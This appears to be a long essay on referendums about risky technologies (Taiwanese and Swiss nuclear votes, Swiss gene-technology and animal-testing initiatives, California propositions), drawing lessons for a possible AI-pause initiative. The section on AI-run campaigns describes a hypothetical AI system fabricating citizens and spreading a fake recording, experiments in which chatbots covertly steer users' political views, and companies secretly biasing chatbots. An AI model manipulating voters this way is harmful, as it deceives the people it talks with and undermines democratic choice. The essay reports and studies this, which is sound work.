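The proposal needed 5,000,523 yes votes, so it fell 659,091 short. With the same split between yes and no, a turnout of about 34% would have been enough.

Supporters argued that nuclear power was a stable, low-carbon source that reduced Taiwan's dependence on imports. Opponents pointed to a fault line near the plant, the cost of a restart and nuclear waste, according to Lee (2025) in *Referendum on extending No. 3 nuclear power plant operation defeated*. The referendum's failure is little evidence of which side had persuaded the public. Voter fatigue is one plausible reason for the low turnout, since a major recall election had taken place less than a month earlier, as Li, Ho and Chen noted in *Analyzing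 the Narratives Behind Taiwan’s Third Nuclear Power Plant Referendum*.

Anti-nuclear groups called the result unrepresentative in the National Nuclear Abolition Action Platform's *Referendum to restart the Maanshan Nuclear Power Plant rejected*. Lee thought the results suggested that even the people most affected leaned toward nuclear power. On Orchid Island, which stores low-level nuclear waste, 344 residents voted yes and 181 voted no. But turnout there was 12.1%, so the yes votes came from only about 8% of the island's eligible voters and are weak evidence of what the island thought.

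President Lai Ching-te accepted that the proposal had failed but said it showed that the public expected a diverse energy mix. The proposal would have passed without the quorum, and the government moved away from the phase-out despite the result. An amendment passed in May 2025 already allowed reactors to run for 60 years instead of 40, and the state power company Taipower submitted a restart plan in March 2026. The regulator finished reviewing it that September, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). Taipei Times' *KMT calls for DPP apology over nuclear power U-turn* (2026) reported that the opposition Kuomintang demanded that Lai apologize for the phase-out.

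In November 2025 the opposition Kuomintang and its smaller ally also passed a law returning referendums to national election days whenever the dates allow, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature approves return of referendums on national election days* (2025). The vote on the "nuclear-free homeland" policy was therefore held on the day of the local elections in November 2026. The proposal passed by 7,434,677 votes to 4,557,768 on the preliminary count. Turnout was 62.79%, more than double the 2025 figure, and 37% of the electorate voted yes.

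Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) attributes the outcome to the gap in turnout. That is probably right, because a 62% yes share at the 2025 turnout would have produced well under 4 million yes votes.

The larger group of voters was also less supportive. Yes votes rose by 71% between 2025 and 2026, while no votes tripled. The roughly 6.1 million additional valid votes split almost evenly, with about 3.09 million yes and 3.05 million no. This suggests that the 74% majority of 2025 overstated public support for nuclear power, but it isn't a clean measure of what the 2025 abstainers wanted, because the two questions were different and some people may have changed their minds.

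Holding the vote with an election also brought in people who had barely heard of the question. A coalition of anti-nuclear groups complained that many voters learned of it only from the official election bulletin (劉, 2026, *核電公投通過 廢核平台：公投不是空白授權*). Joule Post's figures lend this some support, as about 4.5% of ballots were blank or invalid, compared with 0.9% in 2025. Even so, more than 95% of ballots were valid.

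### Who votes, and whether it changes the result

Low turnout changes a result only if abstainers would have voted differently from voters, and by enough to overcome the margin. People who vote regularly in Swiss and American ballot measures tend to be older, wealthier and better educated than those who don't. Whether these differences change many results is much less clear.

Some of the strongest evidence that turnout can change the result of a vote comes from the canton of Vaud, which fined people for not voting between 1925 and 1948. Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid (2016), in *Does Compulsory Voting Increase Support for Leftist Policy?*, found that the rule raised support for left-wing positions in referendums by up to 20 percentage points. An effect that large would have reversed several of the Swiss results in the table.

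But adding voters doesn't always push policy to the left. Hodler, Luechinger and Stutzer (2015), in *The Effects of Voting Costs on the Democratic Process and Public Finances*, studied the introduction of postal voting across the Swiss cantons. Turnout rose, and the average voter became less educated and less informed about politics. Welfare spending and business taxes fell. Fines and postal ballots presumably bring in different people, and neither study was about technology. Their differing results make it hard to predict how a larger electorate would affect a proposed moratorium.

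American research has concentrated on the date of the vote. Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz (2018), in *Election Timing, Electorate Composition, and Policy Outcomes*, examined more than 10,000 votes on school taxes. Moving a vote away from a general election had its largest effect on voters' ages, and older people were heavily overrepresented in low-turnout special elections. The effects on party, ideology and the strength of interest groups were modest. The date could therefore matter a good deal for a proposal that divides young and old, but it probably wouldn't for most others.

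Campaigners in California have little control over when their initiatives go to a vote. A 2011 law moved initiatives off the primary ballot, so voters normally decide them at the November general election. In 2022 about half of registered Californians voted in November, compared with a third in the June primary. An initiative to pause AI development would not have to meet a quorum. But many of the people voting on it would have come to choose a governor or a president, and those unsure about it would probably vote no.

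## Wording, campaign messages and spending

On 23 September 1990, Swiss voters accepted a ten-year halt to new nuclear plants but rejected a phase-out of nuclear power, which illustrates how a proposal's wording affects its chances.

### A halt and a phase-out on the same ballot

The halt won by 946,077 votes to 789,209, according to the official record (Bundesrat 1991). In May 2003 the Swiss rejected a similar pair of proposals.

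| Vote | Ten-year halt to new plants | Phase-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | 54.5% yes | 47.1% yes | 7.4 points |
| May 2003 | 41.6% yes | 33.7% yes | 7.9 points |

Support for each kind of proposal fell by about 13 points, but the gap between them barely changed. An advantage of seven or eight points over the stricter proposal is enough to win only if the stricter proposal would have come close to passing. The 2003 proposal for a halt received 955,624 yes votes, slightly more than the 1990 one, but the no votes rose to 1,341,673.

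The proposals differed in scope as well as duration, since the halt left existing plants running and the phase-out would have closed them. The results therefore do not by themselves show that voters prefer pauses to bans. A permanent ban on new plants would have been a better test of duration, but neither ballot included one.

Scope probably mattered more in 1990. In the post-vote survey reported in Buri and Schloeth's *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 23. September 1990* (1991), 266 of 549 voters had supported both proposals, 191 had opposed both, 83 had supported only the halt, and nine had supported only the phase-out. Of the 83, 62% wanted to keep the existing nuclear plants but build no more. Many of them might well have accepted a permanent ban on new construction. The survey overstated support for the halt, at 64%, so halt-only voters were probably closer to 8% of actual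 voters than the 15% in the sample.

The promise of more time did win some votes. The organizers called the halt a pause for thought, and 23% of its supporters said it gave the country ten years to look for other sources of energy. About as many, 21%, mentioned the danger of nuclear plants. Most of the 83 voters who supported only the halt thought it would neither restrict energy policy nor leave Switzerland behind in nuclear technology. Of these 83, 57% voted for the halt even though they agreed with the opponents' warning that it was a first step toward a phase-out.

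The cross-party committee against both proposals (Überparteiliches Komitee gegen die beiden Atom-Initiativen) argued that a ten-year moratorium made no sense if nuclear power was as dangerous as the campaigners said. This is a fair objection to anyone who calls a technology intolerable but asks for only a temporary halt, and campaigners for an AI pause would have to answer it too. It has less force against people who are unsure how dangerous the technology is, or against a halt that lasts until developers meet a safety condition.

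The wording of the 1990 phase-out also lost it votes. The text said plants should close "as soon as possible" but gave no date, although the organizers spoke of 2030. Of the respondents who could describe the proposal, 37% thought it meant an immediate exit. Among the 83 who supported only the halt, 45% believed a phase-out was feasible within 20 to 25 years. Buri and Schloeth concluded that the organizers could have won over some of them by including a date.

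The 2003 phase-out proposal set dates but lost by two to one. It would have closed three reactors within two years and the other two after thirty years of operation, in 2008 and 2014. A date seems to reassure voters only if it is far enough away. Money may also have mattered, because the business federation economiesuisse put 12 to 15 million francs into the opposing campaign, according to *Zeitbombe oder Wirtschaftsmotor* (Menzi, 2010).

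The halt proposed in 2003 was more complicated than the one voters had accepted in 1990. Under the 2003 proposal, running a plant for more than forty years would have needed a federal decision that citizens could challenge in a referendum. Menzi (2010), in *Kein zweiter Erfolg für AKW-Gegner*, reports that most people who voted no were also against building more plants, so a campaign can lose even when most voters share its main aim. Almost a third of no voters could give no reason for their vote. Menzi blames poor knowledge of the proposal, which is plausible because it was one of nine on the ballot that day.

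### Two votes on genetic engineering

The results of the Swiss votes on genetic engineering were much further apart. Turnout was almost identical, but the gene-protection initiative of June 1998 won 33.3% of the vote and lost in every canton, while the crop moratorium of November 2005 won 55.7% and a majority in every canton.

The 1998 initiative contained three permanent bans:

- making, acquiring or passing on genetically modified animals
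- releasing modified organisms into the environment
- patenting modified animals and plants

The 2005 initiative banned genetically modified plants and animals only in farming and only for five years, according to the official voter booklet, the Bundesrat's *Volksabstimmung vom 27. November 2005* (2005). The ban on releasing modified organisms proposed in 1998 would also have kept modified crops out of Swiss fields. So in 2005 voters approved a temporary version of a ban they had rejected in 1998 as part of a larger package.

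The 1998 Swiss initiative on genetic engineering failed mostly because of its parts that did not concern farming or food. In *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmungen vom 7. Juni 1998*, Hardmeier and Scheiwiller (1998) asked people who had voted no for their reasons. These voters mentioned research (30%), particular uses of the technology, especially in medicine (28%), and the economy (22%). Only 4% mentioned farming or food. Of all eligible voters, 77% favored genetic engineering in medicine and 59% opposed using it on animals. Nearly half of the voters who opposed its use on animals still voted against the initiative.

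In the same survey, 55% agreed that genetic engineering had no place in Swiss organic farming. That statement covers less than a moratorium on all modified crops would, but the result suggests that an initiative limited to farming could have done much better in 1998.

Opponents renamed the proposal the "gene ban initiative", and the name came into common use. When asked what the proposal was about, 56% of respondents described some kind of ban and 7% mentioned protection. The nickname was partly fair, since the text did contain three bans, but 11% wrongly thought it banned all genetic research.

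The two campaigns also had different spokespeople. In 1998, drug companies opposed to the initiative paid for advertisements showing patients. About 3,000 people, including many scientists, marched against it in Zurich, and four of Switzerland's five Nobel laureates held a press conference to oppose it. The 1998 campaign was the most expensive the country had seen, according to *Gen-Schutz-Initianten verlieren einen Abstimmungskampf der Superlative* (Menzi 2010). The supporters were divided. The Social Democratic party backed the initiative, but both of its federal ministers opposed it, and the farmers' union recommended a no vote after a long internal argument.

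By 2005, the coalition behind the crop moratorium included farm, environmental and consumer groups, Times Higher Education (2005) reported. Because the moratorium would restrict farmers, their support made it harder to argue that it would hurt them. Supporters insisted that they did not oppose research and only wanted time to consider the risks, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss back GMO moratorium and labour law*. The biotechnology industry replied that research would suffer anyway, and pointed to a sharp fall in field trials during the European Union's unofficial moratorium.

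It is hard to tell how much the messengers themselves mattered. In 1998, 64% of respondents said that media coverage had not influenced their view of genetic engineering, but people are poor judges of what influences them. Opinion did move in the direction of the opponents' advertising. In 1992, 57% agreed that the technology offered new ways to fight AIDS, cancer and other diseases, and by the 1998 vote 77% did. Who campaigned also depended partly on the wording, since researchers campaigned against a text that threatened their work and had less reason to campaign when a text spared research.

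Timing also helped the moratorium campaign in 2005. Before the 1998 vote, parliament had already called for stricter rules on genetic engineering, so opponents of the initiative could say a law was coming. About 44% of eligible voters agreed that existing or planned laws were enough, and nine in ten of those who agreed and voted rejected the initiative. That argument was weaker by 2005. Parliament had passed its law in 2003 without a moratorium, and campaigners launched their initiative in response, according to the German campaign group Gen-ethisches Netzwerk.

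Business also had less at stake. In *Auftrag für mehr Forschung und liberale Öffnungszeiten* (2005), economiesuisse regretted the crop vote but called the moratorium irrelevant in practice, because strict permit rules made commercial growing almost impossible for the next five years anyway. Voters also seem to have found the issue less important. In gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmungen vom 27. November 2005*, they rated its importance for the country at 6.8 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the 1998 initiative.

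Scope, messengers and timing all changed at once, so nobody can divide the 22-point difference neatly among them. The evidence is strongest for scope, because people who voted no in 1998 gave reasons that mostly did not apply to the 2005 text.

### Why support falls before a vote

In a Swiss poll in early 1996, over 70% of people with an opinion rejected gene technology. Two years later, two-thirds of voters refused to restrict it. The poll question differed from the ballot question, and such differences are a major reason early polls on initiatives are misleading.

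Pollsters usually ask people about a goal, such as safer food. During the campaign, people's attention moves to the proposal's text, including its costs, its exemptions and who will enforce it. Supporters have to defend the whole text, while opponents can look for the provision that worries each group most and don't need to agree among themselves.

In *Direct Legislation* (1984), the American political scientist David Magleby used polls on Californian ballot measures to show that support often fell as the vote approached. Support held up better on issues where people already had firm opinions.

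Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan found in *Demanding Choices* (1998) that voters who remain unsure tend to vote no. This can be sensible for voters who dislike risk. If they think a measure is equally likely to make things better or worse by the same amount, voting yes adds risk with no gain on average. The same reasoning could favor a moratorium if voters came to see the technology as riskier than halting it. Campaigners for a pause therefore have good reason to argue about which option is riskier.

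Uncertain voters also use shortcuts. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Arthur Lupia studied votes on five competing car insurance measures in California in 1988. Voters who knew little about the details voted much like well-informed people if they knew which measures the insurance industry supported. A voter who distrusts AI companies could likewise treat their opposition to a measure as a reason to vote yes.

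Endorsements and arguments can cancel out the effect of the official ballot wording. In *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?* (2015), Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan showed people different descriptions of the same measure. The description affected their choices, but much less once they had also seen campaign information. Ballot wording probably matters most for measures that get little attention. A measure's provisions matter in any campaign, because opponents will quote them.

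Support doesn't always fall. In the surveys that Buri and Schloeth compared, the share of people who thought a phase-out was feasible rose from 45% in June 1989 to 59% at the time of the Swiss nuclear votes of 1990. People had been arguing about nuclear power for years by then, and almost half of voters said they had always known how they would vote on the halt. Far fewer people have spent years forming a view on how to regulate frontier AI, so support for an AI initiative would probably be easier to change.

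### Proposition 37

In a well-known case, support for California's Proposition 37 collapsed before the vote in November 2012. The measure would have required labels on many genetically modified foods and stopped companies from marketing them as "natural", but it would not have banned any. Early polls suggested it would pass easily. A September poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times found 61% in favor and 25% against.

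Opponents raised about $46 million, much of it from Monsanto, DuPont and large food companies, while supporters had about $9 million. In their advertisements, opponents focused on the measure's text. They said it would raise grocery bills by hundreds of dollars a year, encourage lawsuits, and exempt some foods for no good reason. The measure did exempt restaurant meals, alcohol and meat from animals raised on modified feed. Supporters argued that shoppers had a right to know what they were buying, and disputed the cost estimates.

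By late October, the same pollsters found 44% in favor and 42% against. The measure then lost with 48.6% of the vote.

Both polls left 14% undecided. Since the undecided share did not grow, the 17-point fall in support matched a 17-point rise in opposition, and the advertising must have done more than confuse people. The final result fits the theory about uncertain voters. If everyone else voted as they had told the October poll, the undecided split about two to one against the measure. (That is a rough calculation, since polls have errors and some people who answer them don't vote.)

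Proposition 37 would have passed if about 1.4% of voters had switched from no to yes, even though its opponents had five times as much money. Voters in Washington State and Oregon narrowly rejected similar labeling measures over the next two years. These results suggest that a popular idea can lose most of its lead and still finish close, and that a mild measure may face the same kind of opposition as a ban if it threatens enough companies' sales.

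### Whether money changes the result

Researchers long thought that campaign spending mainly helped the no side. Magleby found that opponents who spent much more than supporters defeated over four in five measures, while supporters with the spending advantage won only about half the time. Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999), which examined campaigns in eight American states, reached the related conclusion that business groups were good at blocking measures they disliked but seldom passed their own.

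Supporters with plenty of money won half the time, which is better than average, since only about a third of the Californian initiatives that reach a ballot pass. The old figures therefore don't show that their spending was useless.

Causation is harder to establish because campaigns decide how much to spend partly by looking at the polls. Suppose one measure starts with 65% support, and its supporters spend almost nothing and win. Another starts at 44%, and its supporters spend $20 million, raise support to 49% and lose. Spending helped the second campaign, but a simple comparison would link higher spending with defeat. The same problem can distort estimates of the effect of opponents' spending, since opponents may save their money when a measure looks certain to fail.

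Newer studies have tried to avoid this problem. Thomas Stratmann's *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* (2006) used differences in television advertising across California and found that supporters' advertising was at least as effective as opponents'. *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011), by John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser, examined Californian initiatives from 1976 to 2004. It used a statistical method meant to isolate changes in spending that did not result from a measure's popularity, and found that spending by both sides had strong effects. Such methods depend on assumptions that are hard to check, but the two studies took different approaches and both contradict the older view.

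Experiments avoid the problem by randomly choosing who receives a campaign's message. Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton (2015) randomly chose which Oregon precincts would receive an advocacy group's ballot guides by mail, then compared the results with those in the other precincts. The guides shifted votes toward the group's recommendations, whether yes or no.

Even if each dollar is equally effective on both sides, opponents of a moratorium have an advantage because they only need to prevent a majority, and voters who remain unsure will tend to help them. Companies that face a restriction also have an obvious reason to fund a campaign against it, whereas the benefits of a moratorium are spread over millions of people who each have little reason to contribute.

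Campaign spending does not always decide the result, though. In 1988, insurers spent more than $60 million on the Californian measures that Lupia studied, but voters passed Proposition 103, which cut insurance rates, and rejected the industry's own proposal. Gambling companies lost badly with their sports betting measure in 2022, two years after Uber and other gig companies had won with their own measure. AI companies could afford a campaign on this scale, and their spending would threaten an initiative but not guarantee its defeat.

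### Campaigns run by AI

AI could make campaigns much cheaper for everyone. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), David Altman, a political scientist in Chile, describes how this might go wrong. He imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system, paid for by hidden backers, drafts an initiative for mass deportations, organizes the signature drive in days, and fills online forums with invented citizens. A fake recording of a politician endorsing the proposal spreads before anyone can debunk it, and the initiative passes with 58% of the vote.

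Altman argues that AI removes three barriers to initiatives: legal drafting, signature gathering and persuasion. His case is strongest on drafting. Alexander Oldham, for example, drafted his AI Safety Commission measure with help from chatbots, but he had no obvious way to pay for signatures. AI can tell a campaign which streets to visit, but people still have to go there and collect the signatures.

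The evidence for personalized messages is weaker than Altman suggests. He expects AI to write a different message for each voter, which he thinks would be "vastly more effective than any broadcast message". Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested chatbots on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect on average. Filling a conversation with factual claims worked better, although the most persuasive systems tended to be less accurate.

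AI is nevertheless very good at persuasion. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Campaigns also have to get voters to listen. In *Eight Weeks of Stealth AI Persuasion Has Little Effect on Political Views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla report an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot quietly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 21 points.

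A campaign could not expect to move a whole electorate by 21 points, because most voters would never agree to a long political conversation with a chatbot. Both sides would also have chatbots, and voters who heard from both might end up close to where they started. Even so, small effects can decide close votes. Moving one voter in a hundred from no to yes would almost have been enough to pass Proposition 37.

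None of these experiments tested Altman's whole scenario, in which false identities make a proposal look more popular than it is. He recommends labels on AI-made political content, heavy penalties for fake grassroots campaigns, and a compulsory delay between qualifying for the ballot and voting. A delay would give people time to expose a fake recording. It would probably also help opponents in general, by giving them longer to find faults in the proposal's text. In Switzerland, where initiatives already wait years for a vote, opponents of the 1998 gene initiative started advertising more than a year before the vote.

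The companies opposing an initiative to restrict AI would also run the chatbots that many voters use every day. The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that secretly biasing the chatbots' answers would gain a company little, and it would risk a scandal during the campaign. An openly labeled chatbot that argued against the initiative could be far more persuasive, but only if voters chose to talk to it.

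## Repeated initiatives, and defeats that still changed policy

Swiss opponents of nuclear power took proposals to a national vote in 1979, 1984, 1990, 2003 and 2016. They won only in 1990, when voters approved a ten-year halt to new plants. But a law written by the government and parliament has banned new plants since 2018, with no end date, which gave the campaigners much of the policy they wanted.

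| Vote | Last major accident abroad | Proposal | Yes | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1979 | None recent | Local consent for new plants | 48.8% | Tightened licensing in May 1979 |
| September 1984 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | No further plants | 45.0% | Approved the Kaiseraugst plant in 1985 |
| September 1990 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Ten-year halt to new plants | 54.5% | Granted no licenses for ten years |
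| September 1990 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Phase-out | 47.1% | Kept existing plants running |
| May 2003 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Ten more years of the halt | 41.6% | Brought in their own nuclear law |
| May 2003 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Phase-out by 2014 | 33.7% | Same law |
| November 2016 | Fukushima, 2011 | Phase-out by 2029 | 45.8% | Banned new plants, with voters' approval, in 2017 |

### From local consent to a ten-year halt

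The 1979 initiative would have required the consent of voters in the host municipality, in the neighboring municipalities and in every canton within 30 kilometers of a planned nuclear plant. It did not propose a ban, but Menzi (2010), in *Spaltpilz Atomkraftwerke*, reports that supporters of nuclear power expected it to stop construction in practice because local opposition was so strong. The government also complained that the text seemed to require a majority of all eligible voters, which would have counted abstentions as no votes. The initiative's drafters disputed that reading.

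The Swiss nuclear initiative lost by only 45,447 votes. About 15% of no voters said in a survey just afterward that they had meant to vote against nuclear plants, although a no vote helped the plants. That would be roughly 145,000 people, more than three times the margin. Menzi's title calls the result a chance no, but this probably goes too far. Some yes voters may have made the opposite mistake, and the initiative also lost in 14 of the 23 cantonal votes, so a narrow popular majority would not have been enough for it to pass.

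Just over five weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In May, Swiss voters approved a revision of the nuclear law by 982,634 votes to 444,422 (Bundesrat 1979). The government had begun drafting the revision as an informal answer to the initiative. The campaigners had asked for a local veto, but the revision instead added national requirements. Parliament had to approve each new plant, and the developer had to show that the country needed the electricity.

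About 50 environmental and anti-nuclear groups submitted the next initiative in December 1981. It would have banned new plants after Leibstadt, then under construction, and replacements for existing ones. In *Kernkraftwerke bleiben am Netz* (2010), Menzi argues that filing it worked almost like a moratorium on the planned plants at Kaiseraugst and Graben, since a yes vote would have voided any license granted in the meantime. The vote came nearly three years later, so even a losing initiative could delay a project for that long.

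Voters rejected the initiative by 931,245 to 762,792, according to Bundesrat (1984). Support was almost four points lower than in 1979, despite the accident at Three Mile Island. However, a national ban was a bigger step than requiring local consent. In the survey after the vote, 54% of respondents had a rather negative view of nuclear plants. Many people who voted no saw no alternative to nuclear plants, a slightly more common reason than support for nuclear power.

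Opposition was strongest around Basel, near the site of the proposed Kaiseraugst nuclear plant. Protesters had occupied the site in 1975, and 74.4% of voters in the canton of Basel-Stadt supported the 1984 initiative. Parliament approved the plant anyway in 1985. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986.

In March 1988 politicians from the center-right governing parties, most of them supporters of nuclear power, proposed abandoning the Kaiseraugst plant because it had become politically impossible to build. One of them, Christoph Blocher, sat on the board of a company behind the project. That November the Swiss government agreed to pay the plant's developer 350 million francs to give up the project (Conseil fédéral, 1988). The developer had lost several times that amount.

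When voters approved the ten-year halt in September 1990, Kaiseraugst, the plant it mainly targeted, had already been abandoned. Menzi (2010) explains in *Denkpause statt Sofortausstieg* that the organizers had kept their initiative going because two other projects, Graben and Verbois, were still under discussion. But voters now had much less to give up by voting yes. Ackermann, Berclaz and colleagues (2025), in *Dossier*, a collection of yearly reports on Swiss politics, also write that the end of Kaiseraugst had weakened nuclear power's position before the vote.

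### Whether persistence or Chernobyl won the 1990 vote

Chernobyl is the obvious explanation for the win. Campaigners launched both 1990 initiatives in the months after the accident, and opinion had shifted since their last defeat, from a bare majority against building more plants in 1984 surveys to a two-thirds majority in 1990.

But Buri and Schloeth found that only 2% of the people who supported the halt and gave reasons mentioned Chernobyl. This understates the accident's influence, since some of the voters who called nuclear plants dangerous had presumably reached that view in 1986. The effect was fading, though. The share of people who considered the risks of nuclear power intolerable fell from 61% just after the accident to 54% in 1990.

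The results give a rough idea of how far opinion moved. The 1984 initiative, which got 45%, was stricter than the 1990 halt because it had no end date, but milder than the 1990 phase-out because it let existing plants run. If voters had faced the 1984 text again in 1990, its support would probably have landed between the phase-out's 47% and the halt's 55%. So opinion probably shifted by two to ten points, and any remaining gain came from the halt's milder wording.

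Persistence alone did not build support, as the yes share fell between 1979 and 1984, and by 1985 the anti-nuclear movement was tired and divided. The company planning the Kaiseraugst nuclear plant knew that a group in the Basel region was considering a moratorium initiative. On 28 April 1986, the day the Soviet Union first admitted the Chernobyl accident, the company's board heard that the group might never launch it because other opponents of nuclear power were against trying again.

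The accident probably produced the majority in 1990, but the earlier campaigns also mattered. Protests, lawsuits, the stricter licensing law and the 1984 initiative had delayed Kaiseraugst for more than a decade. Without them, the plant might well have been running by 1986, and closing a finished plant is much harder than canceling a planned one.

### How a losing side got its ban

The halt expired in 2000, and voters rejected its extension in 2003. By then, memories of Chernobyl had faded and the campaign no longer reached people outside the left and the Greens, according to Ackermann and colleagues. People in their forties were the only age group in which a majority supported the two 2003 initiatives, and that generation had also been critical of nuclear power in 1990.

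Even this defeat brought some concessions. Parliament had written a new Nuclear Energy Act as an indirect counter-proposal, the kind that takes the form of an ordinary law. After the vote, the federal energy office (BFE) listed the act's improvements, including a ten-year halt to reprocessing spent fuel and a stricter duty on operators to plan and pay for closing their plants and disposing of the waste. The act also let citizens force a national vote on the license for any new plant, so opponents would have another chance to block it before construction.

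In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. This time the Swiss government acted before a popular vote, deciding within about two months not to replace the country's reactors when they reached the end of their lives. The Greens had begun work on an initiative that April, but it did not come to a vote until November 2016.

The Greens' initiative would have closed the oldest reactor within a year and the others after 45 years of operation, ending with Leibstadt in 2029. It lost by 1,300,860 votes to 1,099,409, according to Bundesrat (2017), although 76% of voters in a survey supported leaving nuclear power. Four-fifths of no voters said the schedule was unrealistic and would close plants too early.

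Those voters could vote no and still support a slower exit from nuclear power, because Parliament had already passed a new Energy Act. The act, again an indirect counter-proposal, banned new plants but set no closing dates for existing ones, which was close to the main demand of the 1984 initiative. The right-wing Swiss People's Party forced a referendum on the act, and 58% of voters approved it on 21 May 2017.

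Some campaigners still wanted a deadline, and in 2017 a Zurich group started collecting signatures for another initiative to require a phase-out by 2029. The Greens, the Social Democrats and the Green Liberals all declined to help, partly because voters had only just rejected the idea, and the group gave up in 2018. Campaigners who bring back a proposal too soon after a defeat may lose their allies before it reaches a vote.

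### The attempt to lift the ban

Supporters of nuclear power have since used initiatives too. The pro-nuclear group Energie Club Schweiz backed one, known as "Stop the Blackout", that would have ended the ban. The government responded with a counter-proposal to lift the ban by ordinary law, which parliament approved in June 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026). Energy minister Albert Rösti argued that Switzerland had to keep the nuclear option open to guarantee its long-term supply, according to Euronews' *Switzerland heading towards referendum on construction of new nuclear plants* (2026).

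The group conditionally withdrew its initiative on 29 June because the law met its main demand. SRF's *«Blackout stoppen»: Initiative bedingt zurückgezogen* reported that the withdrawal also dropped two other demands, limits on gas-fired plants and a federal duty to secure the electricity supply, which the group thought would have overloaded the vote. Sponsors risk little by withdrawing conditionally, because the initiative comes back if voters reject the law.

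Opponents of the law needed 50,000 signatures by 8 October to call a referendum. They handed in more than 131,800, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026). The Social Democrats, the Greens, the Green Liberals and parts of the Centre party support the referendum. The vote will take place on 28 February 2027, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027* reported.

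Much of the argument is about winter, when Switzerland imports electricity. The shortfall in 2025–26 was about 6.8 terawatt-hours, roughly a fifth of winter consumption, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). Supporters of the law say solar power is too intermittent to close that gap once old reactors shut down. Opponents answer that solar already supplied more than 2 terawatt-hours last winter, and that spending on reactors would take money away from renewables. Business groups and the big power companies are campaigning for a yes vote, but they also say that lifting the ban would not be enough to get a plant built.

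The outcome is hard to predict. An online poll in September 2024 found 53% in favor of lifting the ban, a narrow lead given that opponents have not yet campaigned in earnest. Unsure voters who vote no would also help keep the ban, the reverse of the situation in 1990.

The anti-nuclear side would be more secure if it had won an initiative with a permanent ban. That ban would be in the constitution, and removing it would require a majority of both voters and cantons. The 2017 ban is in an ordinary law, so lifting it doesn't require a majority of cantons.

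### Maine Yankee and animal experiments

Two other campaigns tried repeatedly and never won a vote. In Maine, opponents of nuclear power forced three statewide votes on closing Maine Yankee, the state's only nuclear plant. In Switzerland, different groups proposed bans or strict limits on animal experiments four times.

| Vote | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Maine, September 1980 | Ban nuclear power generation | 41% |
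| Maine, November 1982 | End it within five years | 44% |
| Maine, November 1987 | End it by July 1988 if the plant produces high-level waste | 41% |
| Switzerland, December 1985 | Abolish animal experiments | 29.5% |
| Switzerland, February 1992 | Restrict them sharply, with exceptions | 43.6% |
| Switzerland, March 1993 | Abolish them | 27.8% |
| Switzerland, February 2022 | Ban experiments on animals and people, and imports of products developed with them | 20.9% |

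In Maine, support for closing the state's nuclear plant rose by about three points when campaigners offered a five-year transition, then fell back when they returned to a quick closure. The campaign failed even though the first vote came 18 months after Three Mile Island and the last came 18 months after Chernobyl, much shorter gaps than in Switzerland. The plant supplied a good deal of Maine's electricity, and its owners and other utilities paid for a far larger campaign than their opponents could afford.

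Maine Yankee's owners shut the plant down in 1997 because they decided that fixing its safety problems would cost too much. The earlier votes had not persuaded them to close it. Officials also had few ways to compromise, since a single plant either operates or doesn't.

A second vote can close a working plant if the plant is in trouble, as happened in Sacramento, California. The city's publicly owned utility ran Rancho Seco, a reactor with a long record of breakdowns and rising costs. In 1988 voters narrowly chose to give it a trial period. It kept performing badly, and in June 1989 about 53% voted against keeping it open. The utility's board, which was elected by the same voters, began closing it the next day. The problems that prompted the vote were local and affected people's electricity bills.

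Support in the Swiss votes on animal experiments varied with how much each proposal would have banned. The 1992 initiative, from Switzerland's main animal protection federation, would have allowed exceptions and won about 14 points more than the 1985 abolition proposal. When another group proposed abolition again thirteen months later, support fell by about 16 points. Voters are very unlikely to have changed their minds about animals that much in a year.

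The 2022 proposal was the most sweeping and received the least support. Its ban on importing new medicines tested on animals threatened patients as well as researchers, and the vote took place during a pandemic, when most people had recently been vaccinated. No member of parliament's larger chamber voted for it. The organizers had expanded their demand after three defeats, so the drop in support is not surprising.

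This series of initiatives still changed policy. Parliament tightened the Animal Protection Act in 1991 as an indirect counter-proposal to the 1992 initiative, requiring researchers to show more clearly that an experiment was necessary. The number of animals used in Swiss experiments fell from almost 2 million in 1983 to under 600,000 in 2020. The initiatives explain only part of that fall, since cheaper alternatives such as cell cultures also contributed.

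### Proposition 15 and California's nuclear laws

In June 1976, Californians rejected a measure on nuclear power by about two to one. The state has not approved a new nuclear plant since.

The measure, Proposition 15, set conditions that the industry would have struggled to meet. It required full compensation for nuclear accidents within a year, although Congress had capped what an operator would owe. It also required two-thirds of each house of the legislature to find, within five years, that reactor safety systems worked and that waste could be stored safely. Otherwise the state would have allowed no new plants, and existing plants would have had to cut their output each year.

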